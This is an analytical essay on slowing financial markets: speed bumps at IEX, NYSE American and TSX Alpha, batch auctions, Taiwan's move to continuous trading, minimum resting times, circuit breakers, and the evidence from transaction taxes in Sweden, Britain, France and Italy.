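The SEC approved the plan on 18 September 2025. Citadel Securities, which handles about 30 percent of US options trading, asked the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court to overturn the decision. It argued that the SEC had not shown that latency arbitrage exists in options or that the tool would target it accurately. It also argued that IEX's quotes did not deserve legal protection from worse-priced trades elsewhere, and that the rules discriminated unfairly and would harm competition. At the April 2026 hearing, Citadel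 Securities' lawyer Eugene Scalia said the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Three options exchanges that expected to compete with IEX filed a brief supporting Citadel Securities.

Smaller market makers took the opposite view. Five told the SEC that latency arbitrage was common and costly in options. One market maker spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses without eliminating them, and another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had forced it out of the business. These firms also have a commercial interest, since the tool would spare them some of the expense.

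On 29 May 2026 the three judges unanimously rejected all five arguments. IEX had no trading data because its options exchange did not yet exist, and the court held that the law did not require any. It accepted IEX's estimate that the tool would affect quotes for less than 0.001 percent of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second. Citadel Securities pointed out that the figure reached 0.2 percent for some options, or about 47 seconds, and wanted the SEC to count affected orders instead of time. The court replied that counting orders would be misleading, because a tool that blocks more sniping affects more orders.

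The ruling is weak evidence that the delay will help investors. Rosenbaum explains that the court only had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably, a standard she calls "exceedingly deferential". Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* likewise describes the judges as deferring to the SEC on both whether the problem existed and whether the solution would work. Some of the evidence was also indirect. IEX had shown that options spreads had almost doubled in ten years while the number of market makers fell, but other market changes could have caused both.

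IEX had hoped to open the options exchange by early 2026. Trading began on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house that settles US options trades. OCC's announcement gives IEX's share of stock trading but no share for the new exchange. IEX planned to add options in six groups up to 30 October, the second on 9 October, so its share in the first week would mostly reflect how few options it had opened.

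## Why few exchanges copy the delay

If IEX lost so little by slowing down, its larger rivals could have done the same and competed for the customers it was winning, but most have not. The most likely reason is that they earn a lot of money by selling speed, so a delay that worked would reduce their revenue even if they kept all their customers.

### What an exchange sells

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) estimates that US stock exchanges charge the buyer and the seller an average of $0.0001 a share each, so a buyer of 1,000 shares pays 10 cents. The fees are low because US rules let any share trade on any exchange and let traders see and reach the best price wherever it is. If one exchange raises its fee, traders go to another.

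Exchanges sell speed to trading firms. They rent out space for a firm's computers next to the exchange's own, an arrangement called colocation, and they sell data feeds that are faster than the public one. A firm that wants to win races on Nasdaq has to buy these from Nasdaq, because a fast connection to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) doesn't help on Nasdaq. At one time Nasdaq offered four levels of colocation, and the most expensive cost about ten times as much as the cheapest and was about 2 microseconds faster.

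The three main US exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from selling speed in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees. Budish and colleagues estimate that the figure for 2022 was $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion, assuming growth of 10 percent a year.

### The adoption game

In their model, each exchange first chooses between the current order book and the batch auction, a design that ends sniping. It then sets its trading fee and its price for speed. Trading firms decide where to buy speed, and then everyone trades.

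Suppose three exchanges and ten fast firms operate in a market where sniping is worth 100 cents an hour, as in the earlier example. If all three exchanges keep the present design, competition pushes trading fees down to zero and the exchanges make their money by selling speed. They can't take the whole 100 cents, because a firm that finds the price of speed too high can post its quotes on a rival exchange and draw investors there. With these numbers, the exchanges' combined income from speed in the model is at most about 17 cents an hour, so suppose each earns 5 cents.

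Now one exchange ends sniping. Its market makers no longer lose money to snipers, so they can offer narrower spreads, and all the investors move there. The exchange can charge a trading fee almost as large as the saving and still offer the best deal, which gives it a profit of more than 90 cents an hour. The other two lose all their trading, and with it their income from selling fast connections.

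If a second exchange copies the first one's delay, the two compete on trading fees until the fees reach zero again. Because neither can now sell speed, both earn nothing and investors keep the whole saving.

| One exchange's profit (cents an hour) | It keeps the fast design | It ends sniping |
|---|---|---|
| Both rivals keep the fast design | 5 | more than 90 |
| At least one rival ends sniping | 0 | 0 |

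The exchanges face an unusual prisoner's dilemma. An exchange defects by removing the speed advantage, and investors benefit when the exchanges fail to cooperate.

In a single round, an exchange never does worse by ending sniping and may do much better. Over many rounds, it has to compare a large profit that lasts until rivals copy it with a small one that lasts indefinitely. The fast design can survive if, for every exchange,

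ρ × Π ≤ S,

where Π is the profit from ending sniping alone, S is the exchange's present income from speed, and ρ is the share of the value of all future income that falls before rivals can copy. In the example, ρ can't exceed 5 or 6 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, this means that the fast design can survive if rivals need no more than a little over a year to copy. The exchanges don't need a secret agreement, because each only has to expect that the others would follow.

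Investors would prefer the other design, and large ones could fund their own exchange. Budish and colleagues suspect that large investors don't because the race costs each of them so little, while its profits go to a few firms and exchanges.

### The assumptions and the case of IEX

In the model, every order goes to the exchange with the best price after fees. In practice, brokers choose where to send their customers' orders, and some exchanges pay brokers rebates, so a better exchange might win less business than the model predicts.

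The result also depends on how fast rivals can copy. NYSE's version of the IEX delay opened 13 months after the SEC approved IEX as an exchange. Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that a one- or two-year ban on copying might be enough to persuade someone to go first. They compare this to the exclusivity period the US Food and Drug Administration gives some drugs that cannot be patented.

A new exchange has no income from speed to lose, so only the cost and risk of entry deter it. These are large. IEX raised an estimated $100 million or more before its approval. Still, the model implies that small exchanges and newcomers, as IEX was, have the most reason to add a delay.

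The model is less successful at predicting what happened next. It implies that a lone exchange that ends sniping should take all the trading, but IEX has about 4 percent. Budish and colleagues argue that IEX protects only some orders, and that its small size gave larger exchanges little reason to fight back. Economists call this strategy of staying small "judo economics". The explanation is plausible, but it means that IEX's ten years of survival test only part of the model. The only proposal that Budish and colleagues consider a complete remedy came from the Chicago Stock Exchange, which never implemented it.

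### NYSE American, 2017 to 2019

NYSE opposed IEX's application to become an exchange. In February 2016 its general counsel, Elizabeth King, told the SEC that the delay was inconsistent with market rules and gave IEX's own order-routing broker "an unfair advantage", according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*. Jeffrey Sprecher, the head of NYSE's parent company, called IEX "un-American", according to *NYSE plans NYSE American to counter 'Flash Boys' exchange IEX*.

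In January 2017, seven months after IEX won approval, NYSE announced a 350-microsecond delay of its own. The SEC (2017) approved it in May, and trading with the delay began on 24 July, according to Markets Media's *NYSE American Debuts Speed Bump* (2017).

NYSE put the delay on NYSE American, its small exchange for emerging companies, and kept its main exchanges fast. This fits the model, since an exchange with so little trading would have had little income from speed to lose. An IEX spokesperson, quoted in Markets Media's *Exchange Speed Bumps* (2017), said NYSE could improve the market more by cutting its data and colocation fees, but that "to do so would hurt their bottom line".

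On 1 November 2019, NYSE (2019) announced that it would remove NYSE American's delay on 18 November. It gave its reasons in a filing reproduced in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE American LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2019). The delay had not attracted any companies to list on the exchange, and traders had not sent the exchange more orders. In the shares of its own listed companies, the exchange's average spread had widened from 208 to 292 basis points, and the number of shares on offer at its best prices had fallen by more than half.

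The wider spreads are weak evidence against the delay. When NYSE American introduced it, the exchange also replaced a floor-based market with a fully electronic one and withdrew several types of order. NYSE planned to bring back human market makers as well as remove the delay. NYSE also compared the exchange only with its own past, not with similar shares elsewhere. Even if the delay harmed trading there, it may not do so at IEX, since Zhu concludes that a few differences in design gave the two delays very different effects.

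The lack of new orders is better evidence, because the delay was meant to attract them. But NYSE American lost little business to faster rivals, as its share of trading in its own listed companies fell only from 12.1 to 11.5 percent. The delay it gave up had attracted no new customers, perhaps because traders who wanted a delay could already use IEX.

### Delays that exempt some orders

A symmetric speed bump delays every message equally. By itself, it leaves the race unchanged, as IEX's coil would if the exchange didn't also reprice pegged orders. An asymmetric speed bump lets some messages skip the delay. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) classifies IEX's speed bump as asymmetric because the repricing skips the delay.

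The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a more direct version in 2016. It would have delayed an incoming order by 350 microseconds if the order could trade immediately against a posted quote, as a sniper's would, but let market makers cancel their quotes without delay. In the London data, about nine in ten races were decided by less than 200 microseconds, so a head start of 350 would probably have let fast market makers escape most sniping.

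A revised proposal in 2017 gave the exemption only to approved market makers that met minimum quoting requirements. The SEC's staff approved it that October, but the commissioners put the approval on hold within days, according to Chen and colleagues. Larger exchanges opposed the plan. NYSE's parent group then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

The larger exchanges' opposition to the Chicago design is a reason to doubt that exchanges avoid delays only because customers don't want them. They would have had little reason to fight a design they expected to attract nobody. They may also have sincerely objected to quotes that vanish while an order waits.

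In 2019 Cboe, another large exchange group, proposed a four-millisecond delay on its EDGA exchange for incoming orders that would trade against posted quotes. The SEC rejected it in February 2020, finding that Cboe had not shown the rule avoided unfair discrimination between traders. Six months later the SEC approved IEX's D-Limit order, which also favours whoever posted the quote. One difference is that IEX's computer reprices a D-Limit order for its owner, so a slow investor gets the same protection as a fast one. On EDGA, a market maker would have had to notice the news and cancel its own quote within the four milliseconds.

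### TSX Alpha and the sale of a head start

Canada provides the best evidence of what an asymmetric delay does. On 21 September 2015 the TMX Group, which runs the Toronto Stock Exchange, relaunched its smaller exchange, Alpha, with a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds on incoming orders. Traders could avoid the delay by paying a higher fee for *post-only* orders, which can add a quote to the book but can't trade against an existing one. They could also cancel these orders without delay, but each order had to be for at least 500 shares.

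Suppose a pension fund wants 4,000 shares and its broker sees 1,000 on offer at the same price on each of four exchanges, including Alpha. The broker sends an order to all four at once. Three trade immediately, but the fourth waits at Alpha. A fast market maker on Alpha sees the other trades, guesses that a large buyer has arrived, and cancels its offer. If the delay were fixed, the broker could send the Alpha order first so that all four arrived together, but it can't do this reliably when the delay is random. When a household sends an order for 100 shares only to Alpha, the market maker sees no such trades elsewhere and is willing to fill it.

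Chen and colleagues studied 232 Canadian shares before and after the change. When large orders used up the best price, the proportion of shares on offer at Alpha that disappeared before anyone could trade with them rose from 15 to 66 percent. Orders that went to a single exchange and left the best price in place rose from 18 to 46 percent of Alpha's trading. Liquidity providers on Alpha (the traders who post quotes there) earned 1.23 cents a share more than before, after allowing for price moves in the 20 seconds after a trade.

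Other exchanges now handled more of the large orders that Alpha's market makers were avoiding. Market makers there lost more to adverse selection and widened their spreads to compensate. The average spread across the four main exchanges rose by 0.24 cents, from about 3.5 cents. Traders more often had to accept a worse price to complete an order, even though the number of shares displayed at the best price grew by about 17 percent.

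Alpha also changed its fees and lost its order protection on the same day. To isolate the delay's effect, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with almost the same fees and no delay. Posting quotes was more profitable on Alpha only when its book contained orders exempt from the delay, which is strong evidence that the exemption was responsible. The evidence that the delay harmed the whole market is less direct because it relies on comparing spreads before and after the change. But spreads widened only for shares whose prices large orders tend to move, as expected if the delay was the cause. This pattern had not appeared when three other Canadian exchanges adopted similar fees without a delay.

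Alpha's delay created a speed advantage, which the exchange sold through an exemption from the delay. Only firms that could react in under a millisecond could use the exemption. Fast liquidity providers earned about half a cent a share more on Alpha than on CX-2, while slow ones earned 0.65 cents less. IEX also charged for the hidden orders it protected, but its customers did not need fast equipment to benefit.

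The relaunch drove away some of Alpha's customers. Its market share fell from almost 15 percent to about 4 percent in the first week, and had recovered only to 8 or 9 percent by December. However, the TMX Group, Canada's largest exchange group, did not face the loss that deters exchanges in the adoption game. An exchange that ends sniping can no longer sell speed, whereas Alpha could charge for a head start created by its own delay. That may be why TMX was willing to try a delay.

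## Slowing a whole market at once

Traders who disliked the delay at IEX or Alpha could send their orders to another exchange. They lose that option when a regulator slows every exchange in a country, or when an exchange that handles nearly all the trading imposes a delay. Either can slow trading by replacing continuous trading with auctions, making traders leave each quote in place for a minimum time, or halting trading after a sharp move in prices.

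### How a batch auction works

In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at one price. *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* (Budish, 2015) suggests intervals of 10 or 100 milliseconds. During the interval, traders can send, change or withdraw orders without other traders seeing them. The exchange then adds up how many shares people would buy and sell at each price, and finds the price where supply meets demand. Here is an invented auction with six orders.

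| Order | Price limit | Shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | pays up to £10.03 | 300 | buys 300 at £10.01 |
| Buyer B | pays up to £10.01 | 200 | buys 100 at £10.01 |
| Buyer C | pays up to £9.99 | 400 | no trade |
| Seller D | accepts £9.98 or more | 200 | sells 200 at £10.01 |
| Seller E | accepts £10.01 or more | 200 | sells 200 at £10.01 |
| Seller F | accepts £10.04 or more | 300 | no trade |

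At £10.01, buyers want 500 shares and sellers offer 400, so 400 change hands. At £10.00 only D would sell, and at £10.02 only A would buy. Everyone who trades gets the same price, even D, who would have accepted £9.98.

The exchange publishes the unfilled orders and carries them over to the next auction. If another buyer had also bid £10.01, the exchange would first have filled any order left over from an earlier auction. Orders from the same interval would have split the remaining shares in proportion to their size, regardless of which arrived first.

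### What a faster connection is still worth

Suppose auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, and one firm needs 1 millisecond to react to news while another needs 1.1. If the news arrives in the first 98.9 milliseconds, both firms can change their orders in time. If it arrives in the last millisecond, neither can. The faster firm has an advantage only when the news arrives in the 0.1 milliseconds between, which is 0.1 percent of the time. In continuous trading, the faster firm would win every race between the two.

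The interval between auctions must be much longer than the differences in speed between firms. With an auction every millisecond, the same firm would have an advantage 10 percent of the time, and faster equipment might be worth buying again.

The auction also helps a market maker that reacts too late. Suppose it is offering 100 shares at £10.02 when news raises their value to £10.12. In continuous trading, the first buyer gets them at £10.02. In the auction, a buyer who bids £10.02 loses to one who bids £10.05. If at least two buyers have seen the news, they push the price close to £10.12, and the market maker loses almost nothing.

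The auction is much easier to enforce than a limit on the speed of firms' equipment. It removes most of the reward for speed, so nobody has to check how fast each firm's equipment is.

A drawback of batch auctions is that investors must wait to trade. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) adds that they cannot know until the auction whether their orders will trade. It also warns that allocating shares in proportion to order size could encourage investors to ask for more than they want. Giving priority to orders from earlier auctions reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it.

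Fricke and Gerig (2015), in a working paper for the SEC, modelled how long the interval should be. The ideal length depends on how volatile a share is, how often people trade it and how closely its value follows that of other securities. Using rough estimates of all three, they put it at 0.2 to 0.9 seconds for a typical US share.

Regulators want strong evidence before they impose such a change, but Budish points out that this evidence can't exist until somebody tries it. He proposed a pilot test. The best evidence so far comes from an exchange that made the opposite change.

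### Taiwan's move to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange used auctions for years after other large exchanges had adopted continuous trading. Between 2010 and 2014, it cut the interval between auctions in stages from 25 seconds to 5. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved overall. *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume* (Tseng) found that traders submitted and cancelled fewer orders after two of the cuts.

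On 23 March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading. If auctions prevent sniping, market makers should have lost more money to faster traders after the switch. But March 2020 was also the start of the pandemic, which disrupted markets everywhere, so researchers needed to compare these shares with others whose trading system had not changed.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, matched Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar companies in South Korea. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, leaving out the months of greatest turmoil. Citadel Securities, which earns money by trading in continuous markets, compared the full year before the switch with the full year after it and used Hong Kong as its control.

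| Change after the switch | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to adverse selection | +36.4% | not measured |
| Cost of trading immediately | +5.1% | lower, inferred from volatility |
| Shares on offer | −3.4% at the best price | more than doubled across five price levels |
| Volatility | +5.4% | −18% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% | +15% |

Some of these results are compatible, because the number of shares on offer can fall slightly at the best price while rising at worse prices. The two studies also measured volatility differently, one by the gap between each day's highest and lowest prices and the other by movements over two minutes.

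Two of Citadel Securities' figures overstate the change. Trading volume grew by 95 percent in Taiwan and 80 percent in Hong Kong, and the table's 15 percent is the difference between the two. Relative to Hong Kong, Taiwan's volume rose only about 8 percent. The same correction reduces the fall in volatility from 18 percent to about 16.

Indriawan and colleagues' estimate of market makers' losses is the stronger evidence because it measures the harm that the theory predicts. The estimate held up when they included the months around the switch, and losses increased more for frequently traded shares, where races are more common.

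Their finding that total trading costs rose by 5.1 percent is less secure. Adverse selection was 4.66 basis points before the switch and rose by 36.4 percent, or about 1.7 basis points. The rest of the cost, which covers market makers' other expenses and their profits, started at 17.73 basis points and fell by 10.9 percent, or about 1.9. These changes nearly cancel out, so they don't explain the rise in the total, which was estimated separately. Separate estimates needn't add up exactly, but the mismatch leaves real doubt about whether investors paid more. For the least-traded third of the shares, the researchers found no change in total cost.

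Investors don't seem to have gotten much more accurate prices in return. Of four measures of how quickly prices absorb information, one improved and three did not change significantly.

Both studies also measure the effects of changes other than the end of auctions. According to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), the exchange introduced new order types on the same day, including "immediate or cancel" orders, which suit snipers because they don't stay on the book if they fail. Taiwan's five-second auctions were also fifty times as long as the 100-millisecond version. The earlier gains from shortening the interval to five seconds are consistent with an ideal interval between zero and five seconds, as Fricke and Gerig's model implies.

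The delay on Taiwan's exchange applied to everyone who traded there, and no faster rival in the country was taking the exchange's business. The exchange ended the delay anyway, saying it wanted more efficiency and transparency. Indriawan and colleagues note that exchanges earn more when trading volume rises, even if some of the extra trading is sniping. A delay that applies to every trader can still end if whoever sets the rules benefits from removing it.

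### Minimum resting times

A minimum resting time prevents traders from cancelling or changing an order until it has been in the market for a set period. Supporters hoped it would stop quotes from appearing and vanishing faster than ordinary investors could use them. On 26 September 2012, the European Parliament's economic committee voted 45–0 for a minimum of 500 milliseconds, according to Flanagan's *What's In and What's Out in MiFID II* (2012). The full Parliament then backed the rule, which Finextra's *European Parliament votes in favour of tougher rules to curb HFT* describes as applying to all orders.

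The resting-time rule would have applied to every firm but slowed only one side of each race. When news makes a quote stale, the market maker must leave it in place until its resting time ends, while a sniper can trade against it immediately. Budish, who wants to slow markets down, calls resting times "likely to exacerbate sniping."

In the earlier invented example, a market maker facing nine equally fast snipers wins one race in ten and charges a half-spread of 1 cent. If a resting time always traps its quote, it wins none and would earn more as a sniper until the half-spread rises to 1.1 cents. At that half-spread, it collects 110 cents an hour from investors, loses 99 to snipers and keeps 11, the same as each sniper. Investors pay 10 percent more, and the snipers still race one another.

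That calculation assumes every quote is less than half a second old when news arrives. A market maker could withdraw an older quote at once, so the harm would be greatest in shares whose quotes change many times a second. Market makers could also protect themselves by offering fewer shares or not posting quotes just before a scheduled announcement.

The British government's Foresight review of computer trading reached a similar conclusion in 2012. The academics who gave evidence on resting times all doubted that they would help, largely because resting times favour traders who take quotes over those who post them. The review was much more favourable to circuit breakers.

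Markets Media's *EU Lawmakers Missing The Point Over HFT Curbs in MiFID II* reported that many people in the industry were "aghast" at the European plan. Critics feared that it would make trading harder and send business to other jurisdictions, according to Euromoney. In WatersTechnology's *MEP Says No to Minimum Resting Times*, Kay Swinburne, a British member of the Parliament, called the rule "unlikely" to survive negotiations. The final deal of January 2014 left it out, according to Treasury & Risk's *EU lawmakers seal deal* (2014). The law instead required high-frequency traders to get a licence and label orders generated by algorithms, and required trading venues to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades.

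SOMO's *How Europe failed to regulate high frequency trading* argues that the final law did very little to restrict the practice. That may be true, but dropping the resting time is poor evidence that lawmakers can't slow a market, because the rule had a serious design flaw and even some critics of the speed race opposed it.

Currency markets have used a version of the rule. In 2009 EBS, a large electronic currency-trading platform, began requiring quotes to stay in place for at least 250 milliseconds. ParFX, a rival that opened in 2013, instead held every instruction, including cancellations, for a random 20 to 80 milliseconds, so a trader with a small speed advantage would often lose to someone slower who was given a shorter delay. Both rules applied to everyone on the platform, but banks could trade the same currencies elsewhere, so each platform was still slowing down on its own.

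### Circuit breakers and the flash crash

A circuit breaker leaves trading at full speed until prices move too far, then stops it for a fixed time. Traders can use the halt to check their systems, look for news and decide what they are willing to pay. Trading usually restarts with an auction.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent on the day. According to the joint investigation by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, a fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

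At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. This suggests that even a very short halt can help, though the selling might have eased anyway.

The pause covered only the futures contract. Many market makers had stopped trading in individual shares, and some of those shares kept falling, a few to a penny. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, but other exchanges carried on, so traders could send orders there. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in shares at prices at least 60 percent away from their value shortly before.

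US regulators responded with halts that apply on every exchange. Since 2013, each share has had a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band extends 5 percent either way, and if trading stays at its edge for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, the whole stock market halts for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent halts it again, and a fall of 20 percent closes it for the day.

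A 7 percent fall in the index halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index never fell 13 percent, although it closed 12 percent down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members had helped design the system, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it. On 12 and 16 March, the index closed well below the level at which trading had stopped.

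### Why traders accept halts and may rush to beat them

A trader who stops alone during a crash may miss a bargain or fail to sell before prices fall further. When everyone stops, no rival can make those trades first. Under the break-even rule, a shared halt adds almost nothing to a firm's chance of losing to a rival, while the extra time may save it from an expensive mistake. Halts are also rare, so they cost exchanges little revenue. An exchange can see at once whether trading has stopped, and a regulator can punish a venue that stays open.

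This protection begins only when trading halts. If investors expect a halt soon, anyone who needs to sell has a reason to sell before it starts, and those sales can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, looked for this effect in Taiwan, where the exchange capped the percentage a share's price could move in one day. They found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but only weak evidence that they did so near the lower one. This supports the general idea of a magnet effect more than the usual fear that limits worsen panic selling. A daily limit also differs from a 15-minute halt because it can stop people from trading at a realistic price until the next day.

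China's circuit breaker is the best-known case. From January 2016, a 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted the stock market for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent, and its loss reached 7 percent within a few minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it was down 5 percent within 15 minutes of the opening and 7 percent about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

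The thresholds probably made the rush worse. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market and trap sellers until the next day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second triggers another 15-minute halt instead of a closure. But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, because the currency was falling and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The speed of the final falls fits the magnet effect, but two days of trading are too few to tell how much of the selling the breaker caused.

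## Transaction taxes and the migration of trading

When a regulator imposes a halt or a batch auction, it covers every exchange in the country, but traders may be able to buy and sell the same shares abroad. The best evidence on how much trading would move abroad comes from transaction taxes, which take a small percentage of the value of each trade. Such a tax doesn't delay orders, but like a delay it adds friction to trading, and it costs frequent traders the most.

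Governments have introduced, raised and repealed transaction taxes many times, so researchers can check whether trading stopped or moved elsewhere. If it moved, the tax sent business to a rival country without slowing anyone down.

### Which trades a small tax stops

Whether a strategy survives a tax depends on its profit per trade. The London figures imply that sniping earned about 2 basis points of the value traded in races. The table compares sniping with two hypothetical strategies, assuming that only the buyer pays the tax.

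| Profit in basis points | No tax | Tax of 3 | Tax of 10 | Tax of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sniping a stale quote | 2 | −1 | −8 | −48 |
| Holding a share for three days | 30 | 27 | 20 | −20 |
| Holding a share for five years | 2,500 | 2,497 | 2,490 | 2,450 |

A tax of 3 basis points would stop most sniping and barely affect long-term investors. Some sniping would survive, because 2 basis points is an average and big news can leave a quote stale by far more than the tax. The first order to arrive would get the trade, so firms would still have some reason to buy speed.

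John Maynard Keynes supported a transaction tax in 1936, and James Tobin did so in 1978 and 1984. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, give the two main reasons for the tax. It should discourage short-term speculation, which supporters blame for needless price swings, and it should stop finance from absorbing more people and money than its social value justifies. Tobin made the second argument, which resembles Budish's complaint about spending on faster cables.

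Critics of transaction taxes reply that short-term traders also steady prices by buying when others want to sell. Habermeier and Kirilenko argue in *Securities Transaction Taxes and Financial Markets* that the taxes can make markets more volatile and harder to trade in.

A tax is also an expensive way to stop sniping. A household that loses about 50 pence to snipers on a £10,000 purchase would pay £3 under a 3-basis-point tax and £50 under a 50-basis-point tax. However, the government can spend the revenue on something useful.

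### Sweden, 1984 to 1991

In January 1984 Sweden began taxing share trades, charging the buyer and the seller 0.5 percent each, and in July 1986 it doubled both rates, for a total of 2 percent. Campbell and Froot (1994) report in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* that supporters disliked how much young people in finance earned for work that seemed unproductive. The government also needed revenue. Barr and Sellin note that calming the market played little part in the public debate.

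The tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers, so foreign investors could avoid it by trading Swedish shares through a broker in London. *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market* (Umlauf 1993), which covers 1980 to 1987, found that a large part of the trading moved to London when the rate reached 2 percent. The Canadian background paper *Financial Transactions Taxes* reports that 60 percent of trading in the 11 most active share classes moved, equal to about 30 percent of all Swedish share trading, and that more than half of all Swedish share trading had moved by 1990.

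Campbell and Froot's figures are a little lower. For the average large company in their data, 44 percent of trading took place in London or New York in 1990. But that average counts every company equally, and Ericsson, the most active share, had lost far more of its trading, with only 27 percent left in Stockholm in 1988.

The clearest evidence of avoidance comes from a group of large American institutions. The legal tax rate for buying and later selling a Swedish share was 2 percent in both 1987 and 1990, but the average rate they paid fell from 1.36 percent to 0.26 percent. They traded Swedish shares about as much as before, so the tax had mostly changed where they traded and which brokers they used. Because this shift took several years, the tax's first results understated the eventual migration.

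Swedish investors found it harder to move their trading abroad. They needed a foreign residence or company, and the government charged three times the usual tax on money they moved abroad. Campbell and Froot conclude that these investors were more likely to respond by not trading at all.

In January 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds and other debt. The rate was only 3 basis points to buy and sell a bond with more than five years to run, but in the first week bond trading was about 85 percent below its average in the summer of 1987. Trading in futures on government debt was down 98 percent. The Finance Ministry had expected 1,500 million kronor a year from the debt tax and received about 50 million.

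Very little of this trading went abroad. Traders switched to Swedish contracts that the tax didn't cover, such as forward-rate agreements, which are private bets on future interest rates and work much like futures. People still get this episode wrong. In June 2025 the French finance ministry told Arenas, a member of parliament who wanted a broader French tax, that the Swedish derivatives market had shrunk by 85 percent to London's benefit (*Quelle révolution fiscale pour la France ?*).

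The Swedish taxes did not reduce price volatility either. Umlauf found that share prices and turnover fell after the government introduced the share tax, but volatility did not. Barr and Sellin examined two decades of daily share prices and a decade of prices for short-term government debt, and found no reliable effect on volatility.

Sweden abolished the debt tax in April 1990, halved the share tax in January 1991 and abolished it that December. The government cited thin trading, which hurt small investors and smaller companies, and the closer ties it expected with European markets. The budget was also in balance by then, so migration was probably not the only reason for the repeal. Stockholm's portion of trading in the share classes that foreigners could own rose from 40 percent in 1991 to 50 percent in 1992, so half was still abroad in the year after the tax ended.

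### Britain's tax on ownership

British stamp duty applies when the registered owner of a British company's shares changes. Buyers can't avoid it by using a foreign broker, because they still have to be listed as the owner on a British register. London brokers can trade foreign companies' shares without paying it, which helped London take business from Stockholm.

The American institutions that learned to avoid Sweden's tax paid close to Britain's full rate of 0.5 percent. Because the same investors faced both taxes in the same years, this is strong evidence that the design of the tax matters. However, the records behind this comparison leave out derivatives and American depositary receipts, two of the main ways to avoid the British tax.

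A depositary receipt is a claim on shares that a bank holds for the investor. The bank remains the registered owner, so investors can trade the receipts without paying the duty. Britain responded by charging three times the normal rate on shares entering such an arrangement. Receipts still made up 16 percent of trading in British shares in late 1992.

The duty seems to reduce trading. Campbell and Froot calculate from earlier estimates that turnover in British shares might have more than doubled without it, though this is a rough figure. Bond, Hawkins and Klemm (2005), in *Stamp Duty on Shares and Its Effect on Share Prices*, found that when the government announced a cut in the duty, the prices of frequently traded shares rose relative to the rest. If all investors could easily avoid the duty, they would have had little reason to pay more for those shares.

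Yet the London races of 2015 took place under this duty, even though it was about 25 times a sniper's average profit. The likely reason is that registered market makers don't pay it on shares in which they make a market. The exemption keeps spreads narrow for investors, but it can also protect sniping, because a firm that posts quotes in a share can take other firms' stale quotes in that share without paying the duty.

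### France and Italy

France introduced its tax on 1 August 2012. It covers purchases of shares in companies with a registered office in France and a market value above €1 billion, according to AMAFI, a French finance industry association. Italy followed in 2013 with a tax on shares issued by companies resident there. Both taxes depend on who issued the share, so buying it in London doesn't avoid them.

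Smaller French companies and foreign companies on the same exchange are exempt from the French tax, so researchers can compare their shares with the taxed ones. Most researchers found that trading in the taxed shares fell. In *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets*, Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022) write that earlier studies found a lasting fall of at least 10 percent. In their own analysis, they found only weak evidence of a lasting fall after allowing for short-run effects around the start date, such as investors trading early to avoid the tax.

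Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that the tax reduced trading by about 20 percent in the less liquid shares but caused no significant long-run fall in the most liquid. Long-term investors held more of the taxed shares afterward, as supporters of such taxes would hope. But Colliard and Hoffmann found no sign that this improved the market, and concluded that lower trading volume made it worse.

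Studies disagree about how the tax affected trading costs. An early analysis by the European Central Bank (2013) compared French shares with Dutch ones and found no lasting change in spreads or intraday volatility. *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity and Volatility* likewise found no significant effect on volatility, or on how far a trade moves the price. But Parwada, Rui and Shen (2022), in *Financial transaction tax and market quality*, found that spreads widened relative to untaxed shares. The fall in trading is therefore much better established than any harm or benefit to investors who still trade.

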